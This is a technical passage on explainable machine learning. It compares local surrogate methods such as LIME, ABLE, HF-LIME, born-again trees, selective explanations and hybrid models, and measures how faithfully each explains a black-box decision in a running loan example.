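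The reason this freedom hurts relevance is less obvious. Unless some weights happen to cancel, an input gets the same score as x only if it matches x on every feature in the explanation. Relevance error therefore depends almost entirely on which features the explanation uses rather than on their weights, so LIME must be choosing worse features.

Suppose the black box approves x but refuses a share r of x's lookalikes on some set of features. An anchored explanation must give all the lookalikes a score of 1, so its average error on them is r. If an unanchored explanation can set the group's score freely, the score will be the average label, 1 − 2r, and the average error will be only r · (1 − r).

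| Share of refusals among lookalikes | Error when anchored | Error when free to hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Gain from the better features | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Better features reduce the error by 0.20 with anchoring but by 0.08 without it, and a slightly better fit elsewhere in the neighbourhood can easily outweigh the smaller reduction. LIME then chooses features that x shares with a mixed group of similar people and gives them all an intermediate score. This lowers its average error, but the explanation also applies to many people whom the black box treats differently from x.

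Anchoring therefore has to be in place while the method chooses its features. Changing the intercept of a finished LIME explanation until the total equals b(x) would make the explanation valid, but it would keep the same features and the same lookalikes, so its relevance error would not change.

### Listing the error as an item of its own

Another way to get an exact total is to leave the surrogate alone and add the gap as a separate item:

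b(x) = g(x) + e(x), where e(x) = b(x) − g(x).

For Dana and the least-squares surrogate, this gives

0.55 − 0.135 (income) + 0.122 (debt) + 0.463 (unexplained) = 1.

Anthropic's 2025 work on circuit tracing applies this idea inside a language model. A replacement model, built from parts that are easier to interpret, approximates the original model's internal calculations. Error nodes then add back the difference between the two for a single prompt, so that the corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This requires access to the original model's internals.

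As with anchoring, the match is guaranteed by construction, so it is no evidence that the replacement is good. The informative figures are how often the replacement gives the right output without the error nodes and how much of the result depends on those nodes. In Dana's case, the unexplained item makes up 64% of the total size of the three contributions, so the surrogate does not account for most of the approval.

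Measuring this share takes more care when the model calculates in several steps. Suppose the first step produces a "low debt" signal of 0.9, of which the replacement reproduces 0.2 and an error node supplies 0.7. The second step, which the replacement copies perfectly, approves the loan because of that signal. Someone who looked only at the second step would see a readable feature and no error. Tracing the signal back shows that 78% of it came from the error node, which has no explanation of its own.

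An intercept can absorb the same gap, but much less visibly than an item labelled "unexplained", which shows the user how much is missing. Raising the starting value of Dana's surrogate from 0.55 to 1.01 produces the right total, and the result looks like an ordinary linear model. The offset in latent interpolation has a similar effect if the display omits it. Koriche and colleagues count the intercept towards the limit on length, but nothing else discourages explanations in which the intercept supplies most of the prediction.

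The error item cannot make the surrogate's reasons support the decision, however. At a disputed point, the total without the error item is on the wrong side of the cut-off, so the error item always determines the label. For the applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 0.5, the surrogate's starting value and features add up to 0.40, which would be a refusal. The error item adds 0.60, and this unexplained amount turns the result into an approval.

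## Refitting the surrogate or withholding the explanation

A large "unexplained" item is a sign that the surrogate doesn't suit the input. The remedy is either to fit a new surrogate, using different samples or a richer class of models, or to give no surrogate explanation for that input. Neither option moves the disputed point or borrows from a neighbouring one.

### A new tree for Dana

Suppose the modeller fits a new one-question tree only to applicants with incomes from 3 to 4.9 and debts from 0 to 2. Dana, with an income of 4 and a debt of 0.5, is in this region. Nobody in it earns 5 or more, so the black box approves the half who owe at most 1 and rejects the rest. The best question is now whether debt is at most 1, and the tree matches the black box on everyone in the region.

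Dana's explanation becomes "if debt is at most 1, approve", which is the true reason. The counterfactual is also right, since she would lose the loan if her debt went above 1. Just 20 random queries in the region would usually be enough to place the threshold within 0.1 of its true value.

The new tree agrees with the black box on only 55% of all applicants, compared with 95% for the global tree, but it is still the better explanation of Dana's approval.

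But this region was chosen by someone who knew the answer. A modeller who doesn't know the black box's rule would probably sample evenly around Dana, and then the result depends on how far the samples reach:

| Reach on each side | Incomes | Debts | Best tree with at most one question | Agreement in the region | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.6–4.4 | 0.1–0.9 | approve everyone | 100% | approve |
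| 0.9 | 3.1–4.9 | 0–1.4 | approve if debt is at most 1 | 100% | approve |
| 2 | 2–6 | 0–2.5 | approve if debt is at most 1 | 85% | approve |
| 3 | 1–7 | 0–3.5 | approve if income is at least 5 | 81% | refuse |

The smallest region gives a valid explanation that contains no reason, and the largest reproduces the original mistake. The debt question fits best for any reach between 0.5 and about 2.7. A modeller who widened the region until both labels appeared would stop just above 0.5 and find that question. The boundary search of Laugel and colleagues uses roughly this idea.

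### Pairs on either side of the boundary

Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, take this idea further and train the surrogate only on points next to the boundary. Their method has four steps:

1. Generate 150 points close to x by adding a little random noise.
2. For each one, look for the smallest change that flips the black box's label. Researchers call such a search an adversarial attack.
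3. Attack the flipped point in turn, to get back to the original label. The two results lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the 150 pairs.

For Dana, the smallest change that flips the label is a rise in debt to just over 1, so the pairs would straddle that threshold and the surrogate would use debt. An applicant with an income of 6 and a debt of 0.5 is harder to explain. They lose the loan only if their income falls below 5 and their debt also rises above 1, so the pairs lie around a corner of the black box's boundary. Any straight boundary through that corner wrongly implies that they could lose the loan through a change in income or debt alone.

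Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on six data sets with three kinds of neural network, for a total of 18 black boxes. The best of ABLE's four versions had an average R² of 0.906, compared with 0.502 for LIME and 0.612 for the best of three LIME variants. In 16 of the 18 cases, at least one version of ABLE beat all these competitors.

That count gives ABLE four attempts at each case. More importantly, three of the four versions use the network's gradients, which someone who can only query the black box doesn't have. The fourth version, which needs only queries, averaged 0.831 and beat every competitor in 12 of the 18 cases, which is still a clear improvement on LIME.

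Each method draws its test points from its own kind of neighbourhood around x. ABLE's was small, but this probably doesn't explain its lead, since making the radius five times larger only reduced the average R² of the four versions from 0.908 to 0.890. The scores don't show whether the surrogate matches the black box at x. Because x isn't one of the training pairs, the surrogate may have to extrapolate to it, as in the method of Laugel and colleagues.

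### Curved surrogates

If the boundary bends close to x, a straight surrogate won't fit it even with better samples. HF-LIME, the method in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, changes both the samples and the surrogate. It picks a random direction from x and then a random distance, with short distances more likely, so that the samples follow LIME's closeness weights without reweighting. It then fits a sum of hinge functions to these samples. A hinge function such as max(0, income − 5) is zero up to an income of 5 and rises steadily after that, so adding several gives a line with bends.

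The paper reports that HF-LIME reduces error by an average of 32% relative to LEMON, an earlier method that uses the same sampling with a linear surrogate. LEMON's error was 47% below LIME's, and HF-LIME's was about 65% below LIME's, so most of the improvement over LIME comes from the sampling.

The experiments covered five data sets, three types of black box and six neighbourhood widths. How much the bends help depends on the black box. These are the root-mean-square errors at LIME's default width:

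| Data set | Forest: LIME | Forest: LEMON | Forest: HF-LIME | Network: LIME | Network: LEMON | Network: HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.376 | 0.124 | 0.065 | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| Diabetes | 0.247 | 0.100 | 0.062 | 0.242 | 0.145 | 0.139 |
| Breast cancer | 0.367 | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.985 | 0.228 | 0.287 |
| Credit | 0.320 | 0.145 | 0.090 | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |
| Liver disease | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.471 | 0.297 | 0.269 |

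For random forests, the curved surrogate cut LEMON's error by 27% to 48%. For neural networks, it reduced the error only slightly on three data sets and increased it on the breast cancer data. An error of 0.3 is large for a probability. If the surrogate is typically off by that much, it could easily put a black-box score between 0.2 and 0.8 on the wrong side of the cut-off.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* fits an ordinary decision tree to LIME's samples and converts it into a small neural network with the same splits. It replaces each yes-or-no split with a gradual one, then retrains the network to imitate the black box more closely. The black box in the experiments was a neural network with four hidden layers.

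The softened tree had the highest R² on seven of eight data sets. On California house prices it reached 0.960, compared with 0.890 for an ordinary tree and 0.297 for a linear surrogate. The exception was Ames house prices, where the linear surrogate reached 0.865 and the softened tree 0.713. On some data sets, its explanations also varied more between runs. On handwritten digits, the average similarity between repeated explanations of the same input was 0.816, compared with 0.980 for the linear surrogate.

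Softening makes the explanation harder to read than it looks. Suppose the tree tests whether debt is at most 1, with a definite yes scored as 1. At the sharpness used in the experiments, Dana's debt of 0.5 would score only tanh(0.5), or about 0.46, if debt keeps its original units. The surrogate's output then mixes several leaves, so the single path a user reads off the tree describes only part of what the surrogate does.

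None of these three studies reports agreement at the explained point. ABLE computes its scores on held-out neighbours, HF-LIME on synthetic neighbours, and the neural-tree study on perturbed copies of the input. With an R² of 0.906, the surrogate's typical error is √(1 − 0.906), or about 31%, of the standard deviation of the black box's scores in the neighbourhood. An error of that size can give an input near the cut-off a different label from the black box's.

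### Letting the local model decide

Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, also fit a linear model for each input, but they then use its output as the prediction. The black box, which they call the teacher, only helps with the fitting. With b for the teacher and g for the local model, the method minimises

½ Σ Sⱼ · (yⱼ − g(xⱼ))² + (μ / 2√n) · (b(x) − g(x))² + a penalty on large weights.

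The first term fits g to the true outcomes yⱼ of the training cases. The weight Sⱼ is larger for cases where the teacher's prediction is close to its prediction for x, and the weights add up to 1. The second term pulls g(x) towards b(x). μ is the error of a single linear model used for all inputs, divided by the teacher's error, and n is the effective number of training cases. The pull is therefore stronger if the teacher is much better than the linear model or if there are few similar cases.

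This only pulls g(x) toward b(x), so the two can still differ. In an example about cars' fuel economy, μ was 2.03 and n was typically 141, so the teacher's prediction had a weight of about 0.17, compared with a total of 1 for all the training cars.

On 17 data sets with numerical outcomes, local distillation always predicted better than a single Lasso regression. The teacher was TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for tabular data. The local models recovered a median of 94% of TabPFN's advantage over the Lasso (range 72% to 104%). These figures measure accuracy on the true outcomes, not how often the local models agree with the teacher.

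If a bank acts on the local model's prediction, a disagreement with the teacher doesn't matter, because the explanation and the decision come from the same model. If the bank keeps acting on the teacher's prediction, the local model is an ordinary surrogate and can be wrong about x like any other.

Choosing similar cases by their predictions can group together people who got the same prediction for different reasons. In the loan example, the black box outputs 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, so every approved applicant counts as equally similar to Dana, and a refused applicant gets only about 2% as much weight. But 91% of approved applicants earn at least 5, so Dana's local model would mostly describe people who got the loan for a different reason than Dana did. Graded scores would separate applicants better, although two people can also have the same score for different reasons.

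Craig and colleagues also check how reliable each local model's features are. They add a little random noise to the fitting problem, refit the model 100 times and count how often each feature stays in. For one car, weight was in every model, but horsepower was in only 70%. On breast cancer data with 17,322 genes, the typical local model used 94 genes, of which about 15 stayed in more than 90% of the refits. One could run the same check on a surrogate refitted for a disputed point, since its explanation is not much use if most of the features it lists depend on chance.

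### An exact copy of a forest

If the black box is a forest of decision trees, a single tree can match all its predictions. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) gives an algorithm for finding the smallest such tree.

The thresholds in the forest's questions cut the input space into boxes, and the forest's label is constant inside each box. The algorithm looks for the best way to split the whole space into regions with a single label. If all boxes in a region have the same label, the region needs no question and its depth is 0. Otherwise,

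depth(region) = 1 + the smallest value, over all possible splits, of max(depth(left), depth(right)).

The algorithm stores the answer for each region so it never solves the same region twice. Finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, and so is checking that a given tree matches the forest everywhere.

Vidal and colleagues used small forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves. The table gives average numbers of leaves:

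| Data set | Whole forest | Shallowest exact tree | Exact tree with fewest leaves | Shallowest tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 |
| COMPAS | 47 | 120 | 37 | 31 |
| FICO credit risk | 47 | 71 | 39 | 16 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 43 | 20 | 12 | 13 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 170 | 79 |
| Seeds | 56 | 451 | 215 | 22 |
| Average | 51 | 567 | 227 | 33 |

The exact tree can be smaller than the forest it replaces for COMPAS, credit risk and pulsars, but for breast cancer it has at least 890 leaves, too many to read as a whole. A single decision is easier to follow, because the shallowest exact trees reached one after at most about nine tests on average.

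Pruning removes every split that has no training cases on one side, which shrinks the trees to 33 leaves on average. Average accuracy hardly changed, from 80.4% to 80.3%, but the pruned tree may no longer give the same label as the forest to a new applicant who is unlike anyone in the training data.

Computing time is another limit, since it grows exponentially with the number of features. Finding the tree with the fewest leaves took about 23 minutes on the breast cancer data set. A faster version took about a second on the same data and still gave exact trees, but they had 20% more leaves than necessary on average across the six data sets. Neither version works for neural networks.

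Even an exact tree can give an unnecessary reason. Two different trees with three leaves reproduce the loan example's black box. One splits on income first and gives Dana the rule "if income is below 5 and debt is at most 1, approve." The other splits on debt first and gives her the rule "if debt is at most 1, approve." Both rules are always right, but the first suggests that her low income contributed to the approval.

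### Withholding the explanation

When no surrogate fits, the provider can say so. Amparore and colleagues complain that people mostly use explanations to inspect models and overlook using them to support decisions. Their LEAF measures could serve as a test that an explanation must pass before anyone relies on it. Since no single threshold on local concordance separates right labels from wrong ones, the provider should first compare the surrogate's label with the black box's.

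A label check withholds the explanation when the surrogate and the black box predict different labels, so the coverage, or share of cases that get an explanation, equals the rate at which the two models agree. With ILLUME's logistic surrogate and a LightGBM black box, coverage was about 95% for the COMPAS defendants but only 64% for the wines.

The people left without an explanation are rarely a random sample. In the loan example, coverage is 95% overall but zero for applicants whom the black box approves only because of low debt. In the churn data, a phone company that withheld the linear baseline's invalid explanations would probably have no explanation for about three quarters of the customers LightGBM predicted would leave. Withholding invalid explanations would likewise turn the gaps in fidelity between demographic groups into gaps in coverage.

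Applicants near the cut-off may also lose out. They often have the most use for a counterfactual, because a small change could reverse the decision.

*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) proposes withholding the prediction as well as the explanation when the system can't explain the prediction properly. Models usually abstain because they may be wrong, but a reliable prediction can still have a poor explanation. The paper's algorithm, REX, learns to recognise explanations that fail to reflect the model's reasoning or that users would find implausible.

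The second criterion is risky for anyone who wants to audit a model. If a black box uses an absurd reason, a correct explanation will be implausible, and rejecting it hides the problem. Abstaining also changes who bears the burden, since Dana would have to wait for a loan officer to decide instead of getting an approval with a bad explanation.

### Sending hard cases to a better explainer

A provider doesn't have to withhold any explanations if it can run a slower method on the difficult cases. In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) start with a fast explainer, a model trained to predict an input's SHAP values in one step. Some of its predictions are poor, and they try two ways to find them. The first is to train 20 copies of the fast explainer from different random starts and measure how much their predictions for an input differ. The second is to train a separate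 model to predict the fast explainer's error.

The user chooses the coverage, the share of inputs that keep the fast explanation. The next table gives the errors at 50% coverage, measured as mean squared differences from SHAP values that take much more computation. The last column is the minimum error in the other half of the inputs, calculated from the first two columns.

| Task | All inputs | Half that keeps the fast explanation | Other half |
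|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| News sharing | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Restaurant and shop reviews | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Toxic text | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.057 |

The selection works well for income and toxic text, where errors are about eight times as large in the rejected half as in the accepted half, but it barely separates good explanations from bad ones for news sharing.

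The rejected inputs get a weighted average of the fast explanation and a slower one based on random sampling:

λ · fast + (1 − λ) · slow.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues choose λ separately for groups of inputs with similar uncertainty. Averaging helps because the slow explanation is noisy when it uses few samples. For news sharing and toxic text, switching to the slow explanation alone increased the error, but averaging reduced it.

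These tests measure closeness to SHAP, so they don't show whether an explanation supports the black box's label. Disputed points are much easier to select, because comparing the two models' labels identifies them exactly. A lender could keep the global tree for the 95% of applicants where it agrees with the black box and fit a new local tree for each of the rest, including Dana, who would get the explanation about debt. If each refit took 300 queries, the average would be 15 per applicant.

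### Hybrid models

In a hybrid model, the simple model makes some of the decisions instead of only explaining them. In *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018), each input goes to an interpretable model first, and the black box decides only the cases that this model doesn't handle. When the interpretable model handles an input, the explanation can't disagree with the decision, since the same rule produces both. Both this paper and *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) define transparency as the percentage of inputs that the interpretable model handles.

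The loan example shows what the percentage can hide:

| Rules in the interpretable part | Transparency | Decisions that differ from the black box | Left to the black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if income is at least 5 | 50% | none | everyone who earns less |
| Also approve if debt is at most 1 | 55% | none | refused applicants only |
| Approve if income is at least 5, otherwise refuse | 100% | 5% | nobody |

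The second version explains Dana's approval correctly and changes no decision, but every applicant without an explanation was refused. The third explains every decision, but Dana is refused the loan. An ordinary surrogate would have given her a wrong explanation of an approval, whereas the hybrid uses the surrogate's mistaken output as the decision and explains that refusal accurately.

Whether that is a bad trade depends on which model is right about the applicants they disagree on. Ferry and Laberge (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, argue that moving some inputs to a simple model can improve predictions by reducing overfitting. Their method, HybridCORELS, lets the user set an exact level of transparency and finds a list of rules that is provably the best for that level. In their experiments, it predicted as well as the black box alone, and sometimes better. Those results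 are averages over all inputs, so the hybrid could still be less accurate for a small group like Dana's.
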